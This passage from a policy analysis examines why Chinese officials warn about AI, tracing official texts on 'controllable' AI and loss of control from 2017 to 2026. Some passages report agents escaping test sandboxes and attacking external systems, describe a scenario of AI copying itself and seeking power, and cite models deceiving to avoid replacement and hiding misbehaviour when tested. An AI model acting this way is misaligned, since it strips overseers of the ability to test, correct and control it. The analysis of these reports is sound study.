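2. AI changes cyberattack and defence. Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as markers of a new stage in which AI fights AI. Attackers can find flaws quickly and in bulk, which endangers China's critical infrastructure.
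3. AI makes it easier to steal and leak secrets. Foreign spies use it to gather data, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products. Outsiders can also take remote control of devices through open-source agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves), such as the "Lobster" tools that became popular in early 2026.
4. Monopoly makes technological development more unequal. Certain countries invoke national security to restrict exports, dominate industry standards and keep their systems closed.
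5. AI disrupts the way the state governs society. Opaque algorithms and poisoned data can amplify prejudice, automated decisions make it hard to assign responsibility, and the law lags behind.
6. AI transforms warfare. Chen says that in the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, it has been moving from a supporting role to a key one.

The regime's security comes first. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes Chen as saying that hostile use of AI poses "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". "Institutional security" (制度安全) here means the safety of the socialist system.

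None of Chen's six risks is AI escaping human control. The third and fifth come closest, but an agent that a foreign hacker has taken over is still under somebody's control, and unclear responsibility for a decision is mainly a problem for courts and managers. Halter's commentary on the article, *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's Great Fear of AI", 2026), concludes that the Party worries above all about its mastery of politics. Halter adds that China's leaders have said little about runaway AI development, unlike their American and European counterparts.

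But less than two weeks before Chen's article came out, the regulator that publishes the magazine had warned of that same danger. On 1 September Wang Lihong, deputy director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference for China's annual cybersecurity week. The state broadcaster 央视新闻 reported the list in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) ("Cyberspace Administration: AI Currently Faces Five Main Security Risks").

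Wang Lihong's first point was technical flaws that nobody can fully remove, and the second was the risk of extreme loss of control (极端失控风险). Wang said several technology giants had recently disclosed incidents in which agents undergoing safety evaluations escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments), evaded other limits and attacked real external systems. Harmful content came only fourth, together with biological research and jobs.

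Chen and Wang Lihong serve the same Party under the same doctrine, so their jobs explain the differences between their lists more easily than doctrine does. According to the China Leadership Monitor, the leadership created the Ministry of State Security in 1983 by merging two intelligence bodies, partly because opening the country to foreigners had increased the risk of infiltration. In April 2026, Chen listed threats of every kind to China, beginning with foreign-backed subversion and ending with the technology contest among great powers (Trivium China, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026). Wang Lihong's bureau deals with failures of computer systems, which include an agent breaking out of a test environment.

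The contrast supports the view that interests explain the safety language, but it also changes Colville's version, because the interests seem to be those of particular agencies as well as the Party's. Chen's omission is therefore weak evidence that the leadership does not fear loss of control, and even weaker evidence that doctrine stopped him from mentioning it.

Chen's 2026 article was probably a regular contribution rather than a reply to anyone, even though it came out on the weekend when Beijing dismissed American calls to slow AI development. Rao (2026) notes the coincidence in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chen had also written for one of the regulator's magazines the previous September, when he accused certain countries of suppressing China's cyber industry, according to Jiang (2025) in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*.

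Chen had already raised political concerns in an earlier article in the regulator's journal, which mentioned "AI-driven cognitive warfare", according to Liu's *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China’s infrastructure*. The ministry published a list of AI risks on 16 November 2023. The law firm Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises the main ones as data theft, cyberattacks and threats to the economy and the military. By 2026 political security was first on Chen's list, and he introduced it with the number of people using AI. A party that wants to control political information has more to fear from chatbots when 500 million people use AI.

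Colville's explanation therefore accounts well for what a security minister puts first, but less well for why other officials began to warn about loss of control, since the Party has wanted to control political content for as long as it has governed and the regulator's standards were already in preparation in February 2024.

### Influence in developing countries

Schaefer and Costigan were commenting on the World AI Conference of July 2026, where Xi gave the main speech and China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. In DigiChina's forum on the conference, Schaefer calls the new organisation a bid to compete with the United States over how the world governs AI. Xi is betting that a Chinese alternative will attract developing countries, which cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they did not write. Free Chinese models help, because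 countries that build on them come to depend on Chinese technology. Schaefer notes that China's earlier attempts to set up similar bodies had little success, and wants to see more countries join before calling this one a success.

Costigan thinks China is looking for friends "not from the west, but from the far larger rest". Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and the regulator's new proposal on AI agents has a section on respecting different models of government. Costigan writes that officials in Washington will dismiss such lines, but "they are not the target audience". Costigan doubts that Beijing would apply the principle to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data, its minority languages and traditional Chinese characters.

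Neither writer claims that China warns about loss of control to please developing countries. Costigan's examples concern culture and access to technology. Schaefer expects the speech to lead to more testing of models inside China and stricter rules on what companies can release, which would be odd if Xi had been speaking only to impress foreign audiences.

Still, their account suggests a motive for the safety language, since a country that wants to lead an international organisation on AI has to show that it takes the dangers seriously. Lu makes this argument directly, and mentions the more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state who in 2025 signed a call for international "red lines" on AI. Lu writes that as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders have more reason to show people like these that they share these concerns.

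If the warnings were mainly for foreigners, officials should give them more often abroad and in English than to audiences at home. If the warnings came from doctrine, there would be no reason to expect this difference. The warnings do appear at home. Two days after Xi's speech, Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026) ("Strengthen Risk Awareness and Ensure Safety and Control") told Chinese readers that the country was working to stop AI from getting out of control and turning against human welfare. The commentary added that this did not mean putting AI development in shackles.

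A more recent example is domestic and comes from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* ("Speed Up the Building of a Safe and Controllable System for AI Development"), published there on 1 December, Zhang Hongshi (2026) includes 系统失控, a system getting out of control, among the risks of AI. Zhang heads the academy of social sciences in Guangxi, a region in southern China, and is the academy's Party secretary. The article proposes audit trails for high-risk systems, people who can step in when those systems fail, and safety requirements that apply until a model is retired. *Qiushi*'s website reprinted it.

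However, both texts quote Xi's Shanghai speech, so they may only be repeating a phrase he chose for an international audience. Wang Lihong's press conference is better evidence because it took place at a domestic event and Wang justified the warning by citing recent incidents, not Xi.

The dates do not fit this explanation especially well either. China had been offering the world its own plans for governing AI since 2023 and announced another in July 2025. Diplomacy helps explain why Xi came to Shanghai in person and what he said about inequality between countries, but not why he mentioned loss of control. If Costigan is right that developing countries mainly fear exclusion, that warning would do little to win them over.

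The interests view fits another part of the official language much better. Chen and Wang Lihong both count American technology controls among the risks of AI, and Xi, speaking in Shanghai, urged countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security to cover AI. A government in Africa or South-East Asia that cannot buy advanced chips has its own reasons to agree.

### Chinese models near the frontier

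Lu explains the safety language mainly by the state of China's own technology. While Chinese models lagged, decision makers treated the safety of foundation models as distant and unimportant. They thought regulating applications was enough, and they saw existential risk as further off and less serious than some Western researchers did. Leaders' speeches usually mentioned safety near the end, if at all. In July 2026, with Chinese models approaching the frontier, Xi gave safety a prominent place in a speech in Shanghai, a few days after discussing it at more length than usual at the national science conference.

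If interests explain the safety language more than ideology does, official concern should rise as AI systems become more capable, and officials should refer to particular models and incidents. They should also pay more attention to the models themselves, not only to their uses. Doctrine alone would not explain why the change came in 2026 rather than 2019.

The timing fits this explanation best. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model to coincide with the Shanghai conference, and Samm Sacks of New America, another contributor to DigiChina, writes that it "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers". The warnings also refer to concrete events, as we would expect from Lu's account. Wang Lihong spoke of sandboxes and production systems rather than contradictions or productive forces.

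One difficulty is that the only models Chen names as marking the new stage in cyberattacks are American. Wang Lihong did not identify the technology giants whose agents had escaped. Chinese officials may have been alarmed by what they read about American systems, whatever they thought of their own. American and Chinese models both improved quickly in the same months, so the timing does not show which country's models alarmed them. This matters for policy because officials who blame American laboratories can ask the United States to act, while officials who fear Chinese models have to restrain Chinese companies.

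Some of the concern also appeared too early for Lu's explanation to account for it. In November 2023, when Chinese models were well behind, the Ministry of State Security wrote that AI might soon "fundamentally change the existing national security landscape", Cai reported in the South China Morning Post. The Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety in July 2024. Lu can reply that neither text was specifically about AI escaping control. But the Chinese scientists whose warnings Sheehan traced had been writing about that danger since 2021, so officials had at least heard of it before it became China's own problem.

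Lu does not claim to know whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic", and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on foundation models. A government that becomes afraid when a danger gets close is acting in its own interest, but its fear may be sincere.

### Whether doctrine defines the interests

Defenders of the ideological explanation reply, with good reason, that nobody can describe the Party's interests without using its doctrine. "Ideological security" matters only to rulers who think their power depends on an ideology. Many governments would not care how a chatbot describes politics in Taiwan, but the Party cares a great deal because it treats national unity as part of its purpose. Its wish to lead the world in governing AI also comes partly from its goal of national rejuvenation.

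The answer works best against Colville. The State Council Information Office's 2025 white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's National Security in the New Era"), has a section headed with an instruction to officials to put political security first. When Chen puts it first, he is following a written rule as well as protecting the regime, and his list would look the same whichever motive was stronger. The preceding section makes the people's security the purpose of the whole effort, so an official who wanted to put human survival first could also cite the white paper.

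It works less well against Lu, because any government would want to stop an AI agent from breaking into its power grid, whether or not its officials accept a Marxist theory of history.

A doctrine that all officials share also cannot explain why they disagree. It can determine which harms count as security problems and roughly how to rank them, but Chen and Wang Lihong began with different dangers in the same month.

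Xi's objection to stretching the concept of national security is even harder to derive from doctrine, because his own comprehensive national security concept is very broad. Chinese officials could reply that the problem is placing one country's security above another's, which Xi also condemned in Shanghai. But in his article, Chen applies the broad concept to deepfakes, data leaks and social prejudice, then complains that other countries restrict technology in the name of national security. He objects to a broad idea of security only where it limits China's access to chips and markets, and China's interests explain that better than Marxism does.

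## What official texts have said about losing control of AI, 2017 to 2026

The dispute over why Chinese officials warn about AI depends partly on when they began. If Xi's warnings of July 2026 only repeated phrases from earlier documents, there is little for either doctrine or interests to explain. Official texts on AI go back to 2017 and come from bodies ranging from the Central Committee to a technical standards committee. Chinese leaders have asked for "controllable" AI throughout that period. Officials first described AI itself escaping human control in 2024, in a document without legal force. Xi first mentioned the danger in a public speech on AI nearly two years later.

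### "Controllable" AI before 2023

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017. The plan set goals for every ministry and province, and its main purpose was competitive. It begins with the need to seize a strategic opportunity and build a "first-mover advantage" (先发优势), and it calls AI a new focus of international competition.

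The State Council (2017) told officials to ensure the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (安全、可靠、可控), as translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). Chinese leaders still use this phrase. The dangers that concerned the State Council were changes to employment, damage to law and social ethics, intrusions on privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. It advised officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

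In each case, AI does harm by unsettling society, or people use it to do harm. The passage on risk does not mention a system that people cannot correct or stop. The State Council listed "autonomous control" (自主操控) among AI's new features, alongside deep learning and human-machine collaboration, but presented this as progress.

Xi took up the phrase in October 2018, when the Politburo held its first study session on AI. He asked officials to assess AI's potential risks and to keep it safe, reliable and controllable.

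On 17 June 2019 a national expert committee, set up by the office in charge of the AI plan, published the *Governance Principles*, a list of eight principles for responsible AI that includes fairness, privacy, shared responsibility and "safe and controllable" (安全可控). Under that last heading, the committee asked for systems that people could audit, supervise and trace, so it was using "controllable" to describe a property of the machine. The *Governance Principles* also called for people to avoid misusing AI and for a ban on abuse and malicious use. Another principle called for continuing research into the potential risks of more advanced AI in the future, without describing those risks.

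The same committee wrote the ethical norms of 2021, which gave people the right to stop an AI system at any time and required that AI "always remain under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Xi used the exact phrase in Shanghai five years later.

### The texts of 2023 and 2024

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road programme. It is a diplomatic proposal that imposes no legal duties. It includes the ten characters on human control and makes developers responsible for meeting that requirement. It also says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict. This suggests that Chinese officials knew AI could surprise its developers. The initiative does not describe what would happen if control failed.

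Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. It has no legal force either, but it is much more explicit about the cause of harm, because the governments distinguished deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

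The Chinese government therefore accepted both alignment and catastrophe as subjects of an international statement in November 2023. The initiative that China had written by itself that autumn uses neither term. The comparison suggests that the language came from other countries' negotiators, though the Chinese negotiators were willing to accept it.

The Central Committee's decision of July 2024 has the highest political rank of these texts. The committee adopted it at the Third Plenum, its third full meeting since the Party congress of 2022. The passage on AI safety is twelve characters long: 建立人工智能安全监管制度, "establish a system for overseeing AI safety". The same sentence calls for stronger cybersecurity institutions.

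The clause does not specify a danger or a cause, so Sheehan had to infer the committee's meaning from the surrounding passage. The wording is broad enough that a ministry could set up an office to inspect chatbots for fraud and report that it had carried out the decision.

### The scenario in the AI Safety Governance Framework

In September 2024 Chinese officials published the AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架), a catalogue of risks and countermeasures that contains their first explicit account of AI taking control from people. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the officials wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. This would create a risk of AI competing with humans for control (与人类争夺控制权).

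The framework lists these steps without explaining them, but their order makes sense. A system with money or computing power could run more copies of itself. If people shut down the original, copies on other machines would survive, and power over institutions would help the system prevent further attempts to shut it down. Self-awareness is the least necessary step, because a program could do everything else on the list without it.

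In this scenario, AI itself causes the harm, without any criminal, foreign enemy or greedy company. The earlier Chinese texts describe people misusing AI or society struggling to adapt to it. But the drafters listed this scenario under ethics, among the risks that arise from using AI, next to discrimination and disruption of the social order, rather than treating it as a technical defect.

According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the Cyberspace Administration of China guided the framework project, and two bodies under the administration released the second version: TC260, the committee that writes many of China's AI standards, and the national computer emergency response centre. Experts from universities, research laboratories and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed. The framework is not binding, although regulators can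 turn parts of it into standards and regulations.

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, made the scenario more alarming by adding a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in AI's intelligence before it begins to gather resources and copy itself. This matters because most safety testing relies on some warning. If abilities grow gradually, testers can find a system that is slightly dangerous and stop there, but a system that improves suddenly might pass one test and be beyond control before the next.

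The document also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). Its new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first and called for people to keep the final say at critical stages. For "extreme situations" it suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control", meaning automatic cut-offs and a single command that stops the system.

These remedies suit the early part of the scenario better than the end. A stop command works while the system is running on machines that its operators control. Once the system has copied itself elsewhere, the command may no longer reach it. An automatic circuit breaker could act sooner, but somebody has to decide in advance which behaviour should trigger it, and that is hardest for a system that has just become unexpectedly intelligent.

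Version 2.0 also adds a warning that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes removing sensitive material in those fields from training data. It warns that criminals could turn open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, into "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer find the proposed response unsatisfying because it amounts to assessing more carefully how flaws spread from one model to others. Version 2.0 also covers AI's effects on jobs and education at greater length than before.

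Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's main audience is Chinese officials and developers, although both versions came with official English translations and the drafters presented the first as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative. The regulator released version 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings the following week, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. If Sheehan and Singer are right, diplomacy is a poor explanation for the framework's warning, the most explicit in any of these texts.

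The warning's importance to the Party is harder to judge. Version 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer cannot tell how leaders rank them. They note that China's binding AI rules have mainly aimed to control political content, and that Beijing still gives more weight to development than to risk. They also think the Party fears AI escaping human control partly because AI would then escape the Party's control too.

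Chinese commentators have described the change more boldly than the drafters of the framework, which is only advisory. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that version 2.0 had brought "existential risks" into policy, and gave as examples the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour. AsiaOne reports that another expert, writing on the regulator's website, said the new principle guards against loss of control that threatens human survival and development.

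### Xi's two speeches to the Politburo

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) summarises Xi's remarks. He began with China's need to win superiority in AI, then discussed chips, data, computing power and talent. Near the end he said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities. He called for faster work on laws and ethical rules, for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable.

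The summary does not identify the unprecedented risks. Xi may have had the previous September's scenario in mind, or unemployment, or disinformation.

On 30 January 2026 Xi spoke to the Politburo again, this time about future industries. In the full Chinese text of the speech, he asked for the same three systems of monitoring, warning and response, and now added that officials should use them to prepare for new kinds of risk such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

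The industries Xi named were quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, sixth-generation mobile networks and embodied intelligence, which means AI in robots and other physical machines. He was therefore not speaking only of AI, and an engineered microbe, for example, can also get out of control. He raised the subject in the last of his five points, after warning local governments against wasting money on fashionable projects.

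The official summary, published the next day, left out Xi's mention of technology getting out of control. In the version that CSIS translated, Xi told officials only to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险). The longer text, which includes the mention, came out months later in *Qiushi*'s eleventh issue of the year (translated as Xi (2026), *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*).

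This matters for dating the leadership's concern. Summaries were also the main record of Xi's earlier Politburo speeches on AI, so he could have used similar words in April 2025 without anyone outside the meeting knowing.

### The speech of 8 July 2026

Xi made his "double-edged sword" remark in this speech, which he gave to scientists on behalf of the Central Committee. In the full text in Hubei Daily (2026), he said this double-edged effect was "increasingly apparent" (日益显现) as AI and other frontier technologies develop and spread more quickly. He called for science and technology to be safe and controllable (安全可控), with better risk assessment, early warning and emergency response. He also called for stronger protection of critical sites and facilities.

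Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets Xi's comparison of AI to a double-edged sword as a change in his tone, from AI that "might go wrong" to AI that "is going wrong". The words "increasingly apparent" do suggest that the harm has begun. But the comparison covers AI's benefits as well as its harms, and Xi had already told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was bringing unprecedented risks. He sounded somewhat more worried in 2026 but did not say what had gone wrong.

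The term 失控 does not appear in the speech. Xinhua's English report, *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026), omits the speech's reference to a sword and mentions only "security and controllability". This omission is more likely due to shortening than to softening the speech for foreigners, because the Chinese news summary that Hubei Daily printed beside the full text also leaves out the sword.

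### The speech of 17 July 2026

Nine days later Xi spoke in Shanghai as president, on behalf of the Chinese government and people, to an audience that included foreign leaders. The second of his four points was about keeping AI safe and controllable. In the Chinese and English texts of the speech, he said that AI should be a "trusted tool" for humanity and asked countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously. He repeated his list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response, this time to prevent abuse and malicious use and to keep AI always under human control.

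The term 失控 ("loss of control") appears only once in the text, near the end. In the official English, which Xinhua also published as Xi (2026), *Full text*, Xi says that with AI advancing at a staggering speed, people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence uses the pattern 越…越 ("the more … the more"). Translated more literally, it means that the faster AI advances, the more correctly people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控的措施越要及时完善).

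The translation loses this link between speed and precaution. Xi made a technology's rapid progress a reason to take more care, whereas in the doctrine of missed industrial revolutions it is a reason for China to hurry. He did not suggest that anyone should slow down, however, and his first point in the speech was about seizing a "rare, historic opportunity".

The translations also differ slightly in Xi's opening questions. In the official English, he asks how to get along with "thinking machines". In the more literal translation, Xi (2026), *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, he asks how humans are to get along with machines "when machines begin to think" (当机器开始思考). Both versions are hard to reconcile with the Marxist argument that AI only simulates thought. Xi's remark about the tool also resembles the July essay in *Qiushi*, since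 both use the verb 成为 ("become"). He was saying what AI ought to be, and the sentence leaves open that it might turn out otherwise.

Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The record supports the claim. Neither the 2018 and 2025 summaries nor the full text of 8 July contains the term, and the January 2026 speech applies it to technology in general. The word "known" is necessary because of what the January summary left out.

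*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's English summary of the Shanghai speech, again omits the sentence about loss of control. It keeps the mention of inherent and secondary risks and the demand that AI stay under human control.

The official summary of each of the three 2026 speeches left out Xi's sharpest phrase about AI or technology going wrong. The officials who wrote the summaries probably considered these phrases less important than the instructions on chips, talent and investment. An ideological taboo could also explain the omissions, but this is less likely because official outlets published each speech in full, which a censor who wanted to keep the phrases from the public would not have allowed.

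The table compares the texts by date, standing and the cause of harm they identify.

| Date | Text and issuer | Standing | Key words | Cause of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | AI development plan, State Council | Government policy for all ministries and provinces | 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable, controllable) | AI's effects on jobs, law, ethics and privacy |
| June 2019 | Governance principles, national expert committee | Expert guidance | 安全可控 (safe and controllable) | Misuse by people; future AI left for further study |
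| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, Chinese government | Diplomatic proposal | 始终处于人类控制之下 (always under human control) | Misuse by people; risks that are hard to foresee |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU | International statement without legal force | "alignment with human intent" | Misuse, or models that depart from what people intend |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision, Central Committee | Line for the whole Party | 人工智能安全监管制度 (AI safety oversight system) | None named |
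| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework, standards committee | Not binding | 争夺控制权 (compete for control) | AI itself, in one scenario among many risks |
| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | Leader's speech, in summary | 安全、可靠、可控 (safe, reliable, controllable) | "Unprecedented" risks, none named |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0, standards committee and emergency response centre | Not binding | 防范失控 (prevent loss of control) | AI itself, after a sudden leap; people seeking weapons |
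| January 2026 | Xi to the Politburo | Leader's speech, later in *Qiushi* | 技术失控 (technology out of control) | Frontier technologies in general |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi to scientists | Speech for the Central Committee | 双刃剑 (double-edged sword) | The rapid spread of AI and other technologies |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi in Shanghai | Speech as head of state | 防范失控 (prevent loss of control) | Abuse by people; risks inherent in AI or secondary to it |

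### What "controllable" refers to

Besides human control of a machine and independence from foreign suppliers, Arcesati notes, 可控 in Chinese AI policy can mean political control or cybersecurity.

Xi used "controllable" in two senses in a speech in April 2025. According to the Chinese summary of that session, he asked for a system of AI software and hardware that is 自主可控, which the English translation gives as "autonomously controllable". This refers to China's autonomy, not the machine's. A few paragraphs later, he asked for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, this time referring to risk.

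The meaning is less certain where Xi used the short form, 安全可控, without explaining it. On 8 July he applied it to science and technology as a whole, then discussed both ethical conflicts and the protection of facilities. His meaning is clearer in the Shanghai speech, where he said under the heading "safe and controllable" that AI must always remain under human control. He must therefore have meant more than political reliability or a secure supply of chips. But he did not say which humans should have control, so a government could satisfy the requirement by giving it to officials, companies or the person using the AI.

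### What "loss of control" refers to

The Chinese term, 失控, is similarly ambiguous. It is an ordinary word that can describe a car, a fire or rising prices, and in official texts on AI it has at least four meanings.

Version 2.0 warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which other people could then use to do harm. AsiaOne reports that the joint guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, which places it among the faults that developers have to detect and repair. In January 2026 Xi spoke of technology in general. Only the frameworks' scenario, in which AI gathers resources and competes with humans, clearly matches what AI safety researchers usually mean by "loss of control".

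Xi's sentence in Shanghai is ambiguous between these meanings. 防范失控的措施 means "measures to prevent loss of control" and has no subject, so what gets out of control could be a particular AI system or the development of AI as a whole. The clause just before it is about how strictly to regulate, which favours reading it as AI development as a whole, but his earlier demand that AI always remain under human control favours reading it as a particular system. Arcesati thinks he probably meant AI systems going wrong.

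Xi's wording may have come from version 2.0 of the framework, whose new principle contains the same four characters, 防范失控, and pairs them with "trusted application". In the same speech, Xi also called for a "trusted tool". That would fit the usual pattern, in which policy phrases in China pass from expert committees up to the leader. But both expressions are common enough that the overlap could be a coincidence.

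### Inherent and secondary risks

Xi distinguishes between 内生 ("arising from within") and 衍生 ("derived from something else") risks. A flaw in a model's design is an example of the first, and unemployment caused by a model that works perfectly is an example of the second. Arcesati doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment as researchers abroad understand it, but sees this distinction as one hint that they might, because the wording could reflect a growing worry that AI systems might behave unpredictably.

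The frameworks help explain these terms, but they weaken the hint. The first version separated risks inherent in AI from risks in applying it, and Version 2.0 added a third group for risks derived from its application. The inherent group includes models that nobody can explain, unreliable outputs and poor data. The scenario of AI seeking power is in the derived group, with the ethical and social problems.

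If Xi's speechwriters were following this scheme, "inherent risks" could mean only that models make mistakes and that attackers can exploit them, without referring to a system with aims of its own. The phrase as a whole would still include the frameworks' scenario, along with almost everything else that can go wrong with AI.

Xi's remedies don't resolve the question either, because a warning system would be useful against both a power-seeking AI and a wave of fraud. Someone mainly concerned about alignment would probably ask for research into what models have learned to pursue, or for limits on training AI systems that nobody can yet control, but Xi asked for neither in Shanghai. Arcesati suggests watching whether the speech leads to more technical safety research or just to tighter regulation of the industry.

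Lu, writing in DigiChina, counts the call for early warning among the signs that Beijing's attitude has shifted. Xi had made that call to the Politburo fifteen months before in nearly the same words, but the prominence that Lu noticed was new. Risk was the second of Xi's four points in Shanghai, whereas it had come last or nearly last in April 2025, in January and on 8 July.

### What changed after 2023

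Much of the safety language in Xi's July speeches was old. The phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" dates from 2017, the warnings about abuse and malicious use from 2019, and the call for AI to always remain under human control from 2021 at the latest. Their use in July is therefore not evidence that Beijing has recently become alarmed about AI.

Before 2024, Chinese officials called for control of AI without explaining how people could lose it, except in the Bletchley Declaration, which they wrote with other governments. The frameworks then explained how this could happen, and named AI itself as the cause. By 2026, Xi was also using the term 失控 ("loss of control").

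Higher-ranking sources described the risk more vaguely. A standards committee described AI copying itself and competing with humans for power. The Central Committee asked for an oversight system without naming a danger, and Xi mentioned loss of control but not its causes or consequences. This could be because doctrine made the subject awkward for leaders, but leaders everywhere leave technical detail to specialists. Xi also did not explain how a quantum computer or a fusion reactor might fail.

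None of these texts mentions human extinction as a possible result of AI, so the evidence that would most clearly refute the ideological view is still missing. The frameworks do count against one of its premises, that officials can think of a machine only as a tool without aims of its own, and against the narrower claim that officials cannot admit China might build an AI that escapes control. They do not attribute loss of control to American companies or to capitalism. The drafters wrote mainly for Chinese developers and would have had little reason to recommend circuit breakers if they thought only foreign systems could get out of control.

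## Who in China has voiced extinction risk, and where

Chinese scientists have warned of extinction risk, which the official texts leave out. In July 2023 Zeng Yi told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and a year later Andrew Yao told a conference in Shanghai that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing. Both men work for state institutions. Serving officials use milder language than scientists, who are themselves sometimes more guarded in China than abroad.

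### The People's Daily dialogue

On 9 January 2026, People's Daily printed a conversation between Zeng and Peng Fei, one of its commentators, about why the whole world was paying attention to superintelligence. Peng began with an October 2025 statement in which scientists and public figures from many countries called for a pause in developing superintelligence, and asked why they were so worried.

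Zeng answered that AGI would be an information-processing tool of roughly human-level ability, whereas superintelligence would surpass people in every respect and be close to alive. He cited research in which existing language models used deception to avoid replacement and hid bad behaviour when they detected a test.

Peng then raised the objection one would expect from Party doctrine. He said that great technological revolutions had always affected the economy and society, but that as the technology matured and governance caught up, humanity had eventually gained the benefits and avoided the harm. He asked why superintelligence would not follow the same 规律, a word for any regular pattern that the Party also uses for its laws of history.

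Zeng replied that nobody could simply compare superintelligence with any earlier tool, because it might think independently and exceed human intelligence. He said the core risk was 对齐失败和失控, "alignment failure and loss of control". If the system's goals differed even slightly from human values, its abilities could magnify the difference into a catastrophe. Training data adds to the danger, since the internet records much bad human behaviour for the system to learn.

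Zeng said that governments must stop reacting to technology after the event, because a catastrophe of this kind might leave no chance to adapt afterwards. They should "always" hold to bottom-line thinking, a Party phrase, and prepare in advance. By using the phrase straight after the warning about loss of control, Zeng turns the warning into an instruction that officials already know.

Near the end, Zeng praised the Global AI Governance Initiative using a second Party phrase, "coordinating development and security". In his last sentence he interpreted the phrase in favour of caution, saying it is better to slow down slightly and make safety solid than to rush for quick results and lead human society into a danger that is 万劫不复. The idiom comes from Buddhism and describes a ruin from which nobody recovers in ten thousand ages. This is very close to existential risk, though Zeng did not use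 the ordinary word for extinction, 灭绝.

Zeng also did not say who should slow down. When Peng complained that some developed countries had the accelerator pressed to the floor, Zeng replied that developed countries with advanced technology had a particular duty not to build superintelligence without rules. China calls itself a developing country, so a reader could take the advice as meant for Americans.

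In the English excerpts in China Daily, this duty falls on all "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China. The editors cut the sentence on alignment failure and loss of control, the research on deception and the mention of bottom-line thinking, but kept a passage on privacy leaks and disinformation. They more likely made these cuts for lack of space than because extinction was a taboo subject, although a taboo could explain the same choices. The excerpts still include the phrase "catastrophic consequences", and the full version had already appeared in Chinese in the Party's main newspaper.

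### What Zeng said in 2023

Zeng was blunter at the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), its first debate on AI, held on 18 July. He gave his "personal view" that both near-term and long-term AI "carry a risk of causing human extinction". In the near term, he said, people had no protection against AI that exploited their weaknesses without knowing what life and death are. He said that in the long term, nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind, and finding one might take decades.

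Zeng's own *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, also contains the word "extinction". The Global Times published the text in English the next day.

By 2026 Zeng had narrowed his warnings of catastrophe to superintelligence. He told People's Daily that engineers could handle typical short-term risks by repeatedly attacking, defending and testing their models. He was also more specific about the cause of the danger, doubting that training on human ratings, the usual method of alignment, would work on a superintelligent system.

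Zeng may have changed his mind about the near term, but his audience probably also affected what he said. In May 2023, two months before he went to New York, he explained to Shen Qiusha of the Shanghai daily Wenhui Bao why he had signed an American open letter asking for a six-month pause on AI more powerful than GPT-4. He thought six months was too short and said AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change. The harms he described were disinformation, a loss of trust and the use of AI in place of responsible people. He didn't mention extinction, although the newspaper's editors asked in their introduction whether humanity would become a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence.

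### Other scientists

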